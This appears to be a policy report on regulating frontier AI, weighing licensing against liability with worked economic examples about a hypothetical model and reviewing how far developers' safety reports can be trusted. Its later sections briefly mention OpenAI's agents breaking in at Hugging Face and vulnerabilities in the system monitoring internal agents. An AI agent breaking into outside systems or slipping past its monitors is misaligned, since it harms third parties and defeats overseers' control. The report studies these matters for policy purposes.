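All of these texts will be hard to get through Congress. The Senate draft probably belongs to the talks between John Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, thought in October that the bill attributed to those two senators was far from a deal. Any bill, including one introduced on 3 December, has to start again if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January.

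The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Schiff would need at least four Republicans, and the President could still veto the bill. Some Republicans support a power to stop a model. Hashim and Irwin report that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backs a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue", though this would not require every frontier model to wait for a permit.

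### Whether frontier AI suits approval

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison between AI and medicines in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They identify four areas in which frontier AI fits this approach poorly, each of which implies a condition that a licensing law would have to meet.

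**The regulator can define the product.** A pill has a fixed composition and dose, but Heron is a set of weights combined with filters, instructions and tools, and Larkfield may change any of them in the week after approval. Requiring a new permit for every change would make Larkfield slow to repair a faulty filter, while requiring none could mean that the approved version is no longer the one in use. Aviation rules distinguish major changes from minor ones, and the FDA lets makers of some AI medical devices get planned updates approved in advance. A frontier law could do the same, so this condition looks difficult but achievable for models that stay on the developer's computers. It fails for open weights, because anyone can change them.

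**Experiments can estimate the danger.** Carpenter and Ezell, like Lyons, think the dangers of frontier AI involve Knightian uncertainty, meaning that their probabilities can't be measured. If testers succeed in 2 of 100 attempts, the statistical range for the true rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%, and more attempts can narrow it. More attempts can't remove the uncertainty about future attacks. Patients in a drug trial resemble the patients who will take the drug later, but Larkfield's testers may not resemble next year's attackers, who could use methods that nobody has invented yet. A regulator could still enforce minimum precautions, but its certificate would show that Heron had passed certain tests, not that the probability of catastrophe was below a known figure.

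**Most of a medicine's side effects fall on the person who takes it**, whose doctor can weigh them against the benefit. The risks of frontier AI can spread to other people. A stolen model can be copied from one computer to many others, and one user's virus can infect people who have never heard of Heron. This difference is a reason not to copy the FDA, but it supports control before release, because bystanders can't protect themselves by refusing the product. Approving a model just before its public launch may also be too late, which is why *Certified Safe* proposes checking security before training.

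**One company is responsible for the result.** A drug's manufacturer controls most of what matters for its approval. Larkfield trains Heron, but another company may rent out the computers, a third may connect the model to laboratory equipment, and a customer may retrain it. A permit for Larkfield can't ensure that the others act safely. The condition is easier to meet at the training stage. *Certified Safe* points out that few companies can afford to train the most expensive models, so the regulator would have few applicants. Other rules would have to cover what customers build.

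Carpenter and Ezell expect governments to learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing, which could make some of these problems with approval more manageable. That supports the order in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025, which puts compulsory tests before a plan for licensing. Supporters of immediate licensing can reply that a catastrophe might happen while governments are still learning. Which view is more persuasive depends on how soon dangerous models will arrive and whether poor tests are better than none.

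### Licensing the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating developers as companies, much as governments regulate banks. This would avoid the difficulty of defining each product and cover more of what can go wrong. Larkfield could leave its weights poorly protected, ignore its own biologists or put an unreleased model in charge of its research. A review of the model it wants to sell might miss all of this. A supervisor responsible for the whole company could look at its security, staff and decisions throughout the year.

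Frequent updates strengthen the argument. If Larkfield issued a new version of Heron every month and each needed a 60-day review, two versions would normally be waiting at once, and every improvement, including those to the safeguards, would reach users two months late. A company licence would avoid this delay.

But a well-run company can make a dangerous model. Larkfield might have excellent security, honest managers and a thorough testing programme, yet get an unexpected result in late March. The supervisor would still have to decide whether that model could be sold, or leave the decision to Larkfield. The comparison with banks is less reassuring here, because one bad loan seldom causes a catastrophe.

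Withdrawing a company's licence may also be too severe a penalty to use. It would harm customers, such as hospitals and businesses, that relied on Larkfield's older, safer models. Officials would hesitate to do that over one new model, and Larkfield would know it. Refusing a permit for Heron alone is a smaller penalty, so the threat is more believable. A supervisor could solve this problem with powers to restrict individual products, but it would then be regulating models as well as companies.

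The spending threshold creates another gap. At Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative figure of $1 billion a year, a company that copied Heron's dangerous ability for $200 million would escape supervision. Legislators could add a separate rule for small companies whose models showed such abilities, but this would bring back some of the problems of defining and testing models that Ball and Ramakrishnan want to avoid.

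Existing approval systems cover both companies and products. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design, its maker's production system and the airline that flies it. The FDA reviews drugs and inspects factories. Under a frontier AI law, a regulator could similarly supervise Larkfield all year but require permission only for a new model or a large increase in ability, not for routine updates. The draft SAFE AI Act contains part of this approach, with government evaluators inside the company and tests of each model.

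## Prevention before release or liability after harm: the economic analysis

Damages and permits can both make Larkfield take other people's losses into account when it decides what to do with Heron. Economists call damages ex post control, because they follow the harm, and permits ex ante control, because they come before it. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine which works better: whether the company or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

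### Shavell's four factors applied to AI developers

The case for liability is stronger when the company knows more than the regulator. A company that expects to pay for harm can use everything it knows to choose its precautions, while the regulator may demand the wrong ones. Larkfield knows more than an official about how it trained Heron, but the official may know more about the people who would misuse it, from intelligence reports or from incidents at other developers. Some of the relevant facts may not be known to anyone yet. Until late March, neither Larkfield nor the government knew that Heron could help a novice to grow a virus.

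Ability to pay matters because a company can't lose more than it has. If Larkfield could pay at most $10 billion, a disaster costing $100 billion would be no worse for its owners than one costing $10 billion. Insurance, which Weil would make compulsory, could raise that limit. However, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) notes that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI from corporate liability policies.

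The chance of a lawsuit depends on the type of harm. A family that finds a harmful conversation on a relative's phone knows which company to sue. After an epidemic, investigators might never discover that the culprit had used an AI model, let alone which one. Even a known victim may decide not to sue, as Hugging Face did.

Courts incur costs only after something goes wrong, whereas a regulator incurs them for every model it has to review. For frontier AI, the regulator's budget is small compared with the cost of delaying releases. If CAISI reviewed 20 models a year on the $100 million annual budget that Sexton proposes, and each review delayed a model worth $1 billion a month to society by two months, the delays would cost $40 billion, or 400 times the budget.

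Liability therefore looks adequate for harm that is limited in size and easy to trace, such as bad financial advice from a chatbot. The case for control before release is strongest for catastrophes, which a developer couldn't pay for and might never be held liable for. Few developers face only one of these risks. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell concludes that combining liability with regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack perfect information and companies can avoid paying some of the damages.

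### When a review is worth the delay

A simple calculation shows how dangerous a model has to be before a compulsory review makes sense. Suppose Heron, if safe, would bring society $1 billion of benefit a month for 20 months, until a newer model replaced it. If Heron is dangerous, releasing it would cause $100 billion of net harm. A review takes two months and always correctly finds whether Heron is dangerous, and the regulator blocks it if it is. Real tests are sometimes wrong, which would weaken the case for review.

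Let *p* be the probability that Heron is dangerous, *H* the harm, *b* the monthly benefit and *m* the length of the review in months. The review saves *p* × *H* on average. It costs (1 − *p*) × *b* × *m*, because the delay is a loss only if Heron is safe. These are equal when

*p* = *bm* / (*bm* + *H*).

With the figures above, that is 2 / (2 + 100), or about 2%. Society gains from the review if the probability of danger is higher than this, and loses if it is lower.

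| Harm if Heron is dangerous | Break-even probability, two-month review | Break-even probability, twelve-month review | Probability above which Larkfield would delay for a two-month test by itself, if it can pay at most $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 17% | 55% | 17% |
| $100 billion | 2% | 11% | 17% |
| $10 trillion | 0.02% | 0.12% | 17% |

The result depends heavily on the length of the review, so someone can reasonably support a two-month review of Heron and oppose a twelve-month one. The monthly benefit should include only what Heron offers beyond the models people already have. If that were $200 million instead of $1 billion, the break-even probability for a harm of $100 billion would fall from 2% to 0.4%.

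The last column of the table shows what liability would achieve without a compulsory review. Suppose Larkfield could run the same two-month test itself and earned the whole $1 billion a month. If it also had to pay for all the harm, it would weigh the same costs and benefits as society, and would voluntarily test Heron whenever the probability of danger exceeded 2%.

But suppose Larkfield can pay only $10 billion, and the probability of danger is 10%. It expects to pay $1 billion in damages on average if it releases Heron now, and to lose $1.8 billion if it waits. It therefore releases Heron, although the expected harm is $10 billion. It would wait only if the probability exceeded 17%. When the probability is between 2% and 17%, a compulsory review protects the public because the threat of damages isn't enough to make Larkfield wait.

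If victims won damages only half the time, the gap would widen, and Larkfield would wait only if the risk were above 29%. Insurance that let it pay up to $50 billion would nearly close the gap, lowering that threshold to 4%. For a harm of $10 billion or less, Larkfield can pay in full, so there is no gap as long as the victims sue.

Courts could also award higher damages for ordinary accidents, as Weil proposes for near misses. Chen and Hua (2026), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, find that making developers pay more than the actual harm in ordinary cases can discourage them from giving AI products too much autonomy. But they also find that when a developer's research specifically aims to reduce an extreme risk, no liability rule produces the best result, and regulation that limits the risk can do better.

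### Harm that nobody can undo

The harm from a release depends partly on whether the developer can reverse the release. Suppose Heron is dangerous and causes $5 billion of harm a month, and people recognise the danger after two months. If Heron runs only on Larkfield's computers, the company can then switch it off, so the total is $10 billion. If Larkfield has published the weights, the harm continues for all 20 months and reaches $100 billion. The break-even probability for a two-month review is therefore 17% for the hosted service but only 2% for the open-weight release. Larkfield could pay for only a tenth of the harm from the open-weight release, so liability is inadequate in the case where review is more valuable.

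Hosting doesn't make every harm reversible. If one customer has already used Heron to create a virus, switching Heron off won't stop the epidemic.

Waiting for more information also has value when a release cannot be undone. Suppose again that the probability of danger is 10% and the harm would be $100 billion. Releasing Heron now gives a 90% chance of $20 billion in benefits and a 10% chance of the harm, for an average gain of $8 billion. That gain would seem to satisfy the FRONTIER Act's cost-benefit standard. But waiting two months for the test gives a 90% chance of $18 billion in benefits and no chance of the harm, for an average gain of $16.2 billion. Releasing a model now can therefore be better than never releasing it but much worse than releasing it later.

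If Larkfield could limit the harm to $10 billion by switching Heron off, releasing it immediately would gain $17 billion on average, slightly more than waiting. A rule that delayed both kinds of release equally would be too strict for one or too lenient for the other.

This calculation assumes that a test can reveal the danger before anyone uses the model. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies the harder case, where information about the harm arrives only after the activity has begun and reversing it is expensive. Delaying approval is then less useful, because nobody learns anything by waiting.

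### Approval, withdrawal and liability together

A more realistic analysis would let a company learn both before and after release. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) do this for products in general in *Regulation with Experimentation*. In their model, a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which at first. The company pays for experiments before release, and everyone sees the results. After release, people keep learning from use. The best policy is to abandon the product if the early evidence is bad enough, release it once the evidence is good enough, and withdraw it if later evidence is bad enough. Without regulation, the company would release the product immediately and never withdraw it, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad.

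The best legal arrangement depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company. If the company receives all of the benefit, making it pay for all the harm is enough, because the choices that are best for the company are then also best for society.

If others receive part of the benefit, full liability makes the company too cautious. If Heron could cause $10 billion of harm, a two-month test benefits society only if the probability of danger exceeds 17%. But if Larkfield earned only half of Heron's $1 billion monthly benefit and had to pay for all the harm, it would delay the release whenever that probability exceeded 9%. Henry and colleagues find that such a company also gives up research too early and withdraws products too soon, so they would have it pay for less than the full harm.

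In this analysis, the best policy is approval without liability when the benefits to others are large enough. The approval standard should be lower than would be ideal if research cost the company nothing extra, because a strict standard would discourage the company from developing products that mostly help other people. When the benefits to others are smaller, the best policy combines approval with some liability.

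In this analysis, the more AI benefits people other than the developer, the stronger the case for replacing lawsuits with approval. That is a problem for people who favour free release on the grounds that AI will benefit the whole economy. But the analysis gives little support to strict licensing either, since the approval should be easy to get. It is also doubtful whether frontier developers need this encouragement, since companies that already spend billions of dollars a year on new models don't seem to be giving up research too early.

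The analysis also bears on whether approval should protect a company from lawsuits, as certification would under Ball's proposal. Henry and colleagues point out that the US Supreme Court let patients sue over an approved drug in *Wyeth v. Levine* but largely protected the maker of an approved medical device in *Riegel v. Medtronic*. Their results support protection only when the benefits to others are large.

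Three of their assumptions fit AI poorly, because Larkfield doesn't have to publish all its test results, withdrawing Heron may not end the harm, and Larkfield can pay only a limited amount. The second and third assumptions make liability look better than it would be for a catastrophe. Because they fit poorly, a lenient standard could be a serious mistake for a model that might cause one.

### Testing with liability or testing with approval

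Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles study AI directly, and they have changed their main conclusion. The first version of their paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), assumes that a developer chooses how novel to make its algorithm. More novel algorithms are more useful, but their effects on society are harder to predict. The developer can try the algorithm on a small group of users, and the trial reveals the harm perfectly.

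They first consider a regulator that requires a trial and approves the algorithm only if the harm is small enough. This isn't enough, because the developer still doesn't pay for the harm an approved algorithm causes, so it makes the algorithm more novel than is best for society. Full liability solves the problem if the developer can pay. But if its payments can't exceed its revenue, the developer is tempted to skip the trial and release the algorithm to everyone at once.

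Combining a compulsory trial with limited liability comes close to the best outcome without requiring the developer to ask for approval. After the trial, the developer knows what the harm will be. If the harm would exceed its revenue, the developer would have to hand over everything it earned, so it has nothing to gain from a release. The remaining drawback is that the law sometimes requires a trial when an immediate release would have been better. Guerreiro and colleagues consider this drawback small because a trial usually lasts for only a small part of an algorithm's life. It is harder to dismiss for Heron, because a two-month trial would take up a tenth of its 20 months.

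The result depends heavily on the trial being perfect, because limited liability works after the trial only if little uncertainty remains. Suppose Heron will earn $20 billion in revenue. If Larkfield knows that Heron will cause $100 billion of harm, it expects to lose all $20 billion and doesn't release it. But if the trial leaves a 5% chance of that harm, Larkfield expects to lose only $1 billion of its revenue, so it releases Heron even though the expected harm is $5 billion.

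In the 2026 version, the trial leaves some uncertainty and the developer no longer chooses how novel the algorithm is. The main difficulty is that developers may be more optimistic than the rest of society. Suppose society thinks there is a 10% chance that Heron is dangerous, but Larkfield thinks the chance is only 1%. Even if Larkfield could pay the full $100 billion, it would expect to pay only $1 billion on average. That is less than the $2 billion or so it would lose by waiting, so it would release Heron without a test. A tax on the expected harm could correct for Larkfield's optimism, but the government would have to know what Larkfield believed, and Larkfield could lower the tax by pretending to be more worried.

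Guerreiro and colleagues now find that regulatory approval achieves the best outcome. If uncertainty is low, the regulator allows immediate release. If it is high, the regulator requires a trial with a limited number of users and uses the results to decide whether to allow a wider release. This works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes and the developer can't pay for all the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues compare the trial to Anthropic's voluntary preview of Mythos.

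Supporters of licensing can cite the newer result and opponents can cite the older one, but neither covers a developer that is over-optimistic and also chooses how risky a model to build. Keeping some liability alongside approval would make sense for such a developer, since approval alone wouldn't discourage it from trying to build overly risky models. Guerreiro and colleagues also accept that damages work well when developers know much more than regulators, developers and regulators largely agree about the risks, and courts can enforce payment.

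The 2026 version also measures social welfare by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares, so in effect it assumes that the regulator is right. Someone who thinks regulators are too pessimistic about AI, as Castro and Lyons might, has no reason to accept that assumption. If Larkfield's 1% is right rather than the government's 10%, the same policy delays a useful model for too little benefit.

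A small trial is also a poor way to detect rare misuse. In the economic model, harm is proportional to the number of users, which is reasonable for misinformation but not for bioterrorism. If one user in a million would try to make a weapon, a preview with 10,000 users would have only about a 1% chance of including one. If it did, that person could do as much damage as after a full release. For this kind of risk, Larkfield would learn more by paying experts to attack Heron's safeguards.

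### Why slow adoption may be best

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) considers delays that are long compared with a two-month review. It asks how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that speeds up output growth but may prove disastrous. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one. If a disaster does occur, some of the industries that have adopted the technology can't stop using it.

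An industry should adopt the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to abandon it later. Industries where a disaster would do little damage should therefore adopt it first, and the most dangerous ones should wait. Private companies adopt it too early because they bear only part of the damage.

In their numerical example, the new technology has a 20% chance of eventually proving disastrous. If it does, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, half the industries using the technology can't go back to the old one, and the yearly damage is between one and five times an industry's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

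In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. They assume that the potential damage grows along with the benefits as a technology becomes more capable. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the present, so a short delay matters less. But when the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

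The size of the effect depends heavily on the numbers chosen. Acemoglu and Lensman discount future output by 4% a year. At the higher growth rate of 3.8%, losses in the distant future therefore count almost as much as losses today. For an industry in which the damage would be three times its output, their formula puts the expected loss from adopting at the very start at about one year's output for each year of use if growth is 2.6%, but more than five years' output if growth is 3.8%. They warn that the values are very uncertain and that readers should interpret the conclusions with caution.

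This supports the idea that waiting can be worthwhile even when a technology is very valuable, but it offers less support for a short review of each new model. In their example, people learn so slowly that two months without a disaster would reduce the estimated probability of one only from 20% to 19.9%. A two-month review of Heron is therefore useful only if the reviewers test the model or somebody uses the time to reduce the danger, for example by repairing vulnerable software.

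Their remedies also apply to uses of AI rather than to the models themselves. They suggest taxes that differ between industries, or a rule that lets low-risk industries adopt AI freely while the most dangerous ones wait. These remedies are closer to the EU's separate rules for high-risk AI systems than to a permit for Heron, which would delay both translators and power-grid operators. A permit that limited Heron to certain customers would be more like what they suggest.

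Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the dangers at the same speed no matter how many industries use the technology. If people learn mainly through use, as supporters of free release think, some early adoption is valuable, especially in industries that can easily stop using the technology. Guerreiro and colleagues cite work by the economist Joshua Gans, which finds that learning through use can justify faster adoption if the adoption can be reversed. This strengthens the case for releasing a hosted chatbot early, but not for publishing a dangerous model's weights.

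### Regulators who fear blame

The formal arguments for requiring approval assume a regulator that tries to do what is best for society. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) instead considers a regulator whom others will judge once the results are known. Such a regulator restricts or delays products even when it isn't waiting for new information. This gives some theoretical support to the claim that officials refuse approval too often, though it doesn't show how often an AI regulator would.

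In the calculation for Heron, suppose that fear of blame leads officials to refuse one safe model in ten after the two-month review. Each wrong refusal costs the remaining $18 billion of benefits, which adds $1.8 billion to the average cost of reviewing a safe model. For a harm of $100 billion, the break-even probability rises from 2% to about 4%, so someone who put the probability at 3% should now oppose the review. For a harm of $10 trillion, it rises from 0.02% to 0.04%, so someone who put the probability at 0.1% should still support the review.

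## How far developers' own assessments can be trusted

The risk that officials will refuse too many releases supports leaving the decision to developers only if developers judge their own models reasonably well. Much of the evidence on how well they do this comes from documents they published themselves, so it shows more about what they disclose than about what they do.

### Grades for keeping promises

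In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including promises to test their models, protect the weights from theft and report on safety. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded the 16 companies that had signed by 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and searched what each company had published by 31 December 2024. A company got a point for each item its documents showed it had fulfilled. Two of the researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

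The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had tested for every type of risk the commitments named.

A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, since it may have kept the promise and said nothing. Most of the commitments didn't include a duty to publish evidence, and a company has a good reason not to describe its defences against thieves. Some of the high scores are also generous. The average for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies that make no images or audio got full marks. Meta got its point for child protection by working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. Wang and colleagues measured how many of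 the promises an outsider could check a year or more after most companies had made them, and found that it was about half.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and relies more on judgment. Seven outside experts graded nine companies after reading evidence on 37 indicators, collected up to 3 June 2026. Five of the companies also answered a survey.

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
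|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F | F | F | D- |

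The letter grades should be read with some caution because the institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. One indicator rewards companies for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, and another covers a company's stance on safety regulation. A developer that tested its models carefully but opposed the institute's policies would lose marks. Reviewers also chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't work out why OpenAI got a C instead of a B.

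More usefully, the reviewers found that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear whether any internal body could stop a release against the executives' wishes. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI that connects a dangerous test result to the decision to deploy. If Larkfield worked like this, its biologists could report in March that Heron helps novices grow a virus, and the managers who wanted to launch in June would decide what the result meant.

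Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. A company that drops a pledge before having to act on it can truthfully say it has broken no promises, so counting broken promises will miss this kind of retreat.

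### Safety reports that came after the model

Late reports are easier to document, because the release date and the report date are both public. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model on 16 April, about three weeks later. It said the March version was experimental, although subscribers were already using it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Both companies had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August, six weeks later.

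Because of these delays, nobody outside the companies could compare the test results with the companies' promises before the models were released. The delays don't show that a model was dangerous or that a company skipped its tests. The companies' excuses also relied on their own judgment of what counts as experimental or frontier. All three releases came before SB 53 set its deadline for such reports. A developer probably couldn't avoid that deadline by calling a model experimental if paying customers were using it for ordinary work.

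### Anthropic's public and private versions

A late report can still be accurate, but to check, someone has to compare it with the company's private records. METR did this in the autumn of 2026 for Anthropic's reporting on how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this speedup because a company whose models help build their successors may have little time to notice a danger before the next model arrives.

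Anthropic's public *Risk Report* (August 2026) estimated that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

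In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR nevertheless agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. They disagreed over whether those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which METR considered plausible. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed already. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

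METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. This doesn't prove the August statement false. METR's estimate was for two months later, and it compared Anthropic's pace with its past pace, whereas Anthropic had estimated how much faster its research was than it would be without AI. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but was quite uncertain about that share.

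Readers can't check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because Anthropic redacted parts of it. The redacted material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast the company's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on commercial grounds.

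Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's cautious public wording in August was therefore closer to METR's later finding than some well-informed outsiders' expectations were. This supports the argument that the developer knows its models best, but it also means that outsiders will rarely catch an understatement unless they can see the private figures.

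Anthropic's February report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) shows that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, in which Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing answer (6% of the sample) as a "no". In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report, including METR's own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

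Anthropic found another error itself. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed in August that a gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it raised its past estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company for revealing alarming facts that it didn't have to disclose, provided it isn't leaving out the worst of them.

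Anthropic's mistakes are unusually well documented because it publishes long reports and lets METR read the private versions. DeepSeek and xAI have no comparable record, and it would be odd to trust them more for that reason. Any law that punishes a company for errors in its reports has to account for the fact that the easiest way to avoid such errors is to publish less.

### Dismissals and warnings at OpenAI

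A company's assessment also depends on whether its staff can report bad news. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

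The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The researchers also say in the letter that they fear messages about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement.

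Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know, and without the investigation's findings nobody outside OpenAI can say whether that happened. Either way, the remaining employees may tell METR less if they don't know which conversations could get them fired. California's whistleblower protection covers reports to the authorities and to certain people within the company, but apparently not to a private evaluator, which is a gap if the law expects companies to rely on such evaluators.

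The New York Times reported in September that security warnings at OpenAI went unheeded. If so, the company didn't act on information it had, and one more test would have made little difference. Bot Mutiny reports that outside examiners from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored its internal agents until 21 July. OpenAI says it has repaired the ones that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

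### When a developer held back

The best evidence for trusting developers is that one of them gave up sales without being ordered to. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview, its most capable model, only to selected organisations. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model could find previously unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser and write working attacks on them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic gave up about two months of public sales before releasing a successor with stronger safeguards, Fable 5, to the public in June.

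Anthropic gave up somewhat less by holding Mythos back than that suggests. It could still work with the selected organisations, and it would have faced lawsuits and worse if criminals had used Mythos against hospitals or banks. It also appeared to be ahead of its competitors in this kind of work, so it risked losing fewer customers than a company in a close race would have. The decision shows that Anthropic's tests could detect a serious danger and that its managers would act on the result. It is weaker evidence of what they would do if a rival had an equally good model on sale, or of what another company would do.

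On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company was holding back again. It had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, though he said no incident had prompted this. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to advance its capabilities research.

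A six-week delay is long for a company in this market, but its effect on safety may be small. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, modelled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Anthropic put Fable 5.2 on sale three weeks before the pause on releases began, so at first it has a new product to sell.

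Anthropic did this even though it had weakened its formal promise to pause. Its conduct was better than its written policy required, while the companies with late reports did worse than theirs required. Written policies are evidently a poor guide to behaviour. A law can make a company keep its policy, but Anthropic's restraint in November was voluntary, and the company can end it whenever it likes.

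### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a penalty under SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU's rules for general-purpose models. New York could not have done so, because the RAISE Act takes effect in January. The European Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months and prefers to begin with private discussions, so it may have demanded changes privately.

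California has had the longest time to act. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the state's SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. Fortune reported that OpenAI disputed this and called the framework's wording ambiguous. The dispute is an early example of how a vague promise can protect the company that wrote it. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in, but mainly under much older law on unfair competition and public nuisance.

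The new laws may already have changed what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It is unknown whether the laws make the assessments more truthful, because most of the lapses described here either happened before the legal duties applied or don't clearly violate them.

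### Dishonesty, haste and honest error

Suppose Larkfield announces that attackers get past the filters on its Heron model in 1 of 200 attempts, when the true rate is 4 in 200. The public would be equally misled whether the company lied, cut its tests short or made a mistake, but preventing each of these would take a different remedy.

If Larkfield knew the true figure, it was dishonest, and requiring a longer report would not make it honest. The remedy is to let someone outside the company see the raw results, protect employees who reveal them, and make the penalty large enough to deter false reporting. A $1 million fine with a 10% chance of detection costs Larkfield $100,000 on average, far less than the revenue from an earlier launch.

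None of the cases above proves that a company published a safety figure it knew to be false. Anthropic's August report comes closest to a misleading statement, because its public wording was firmer than the private estimate behind it, but that estimate was below two. California alleges that OpenAI misled its users, but no court has ruled on the claim. The lack of proof is only mildly reassuring, because a company that successfully hid a dangerous result would leave no public record of it.

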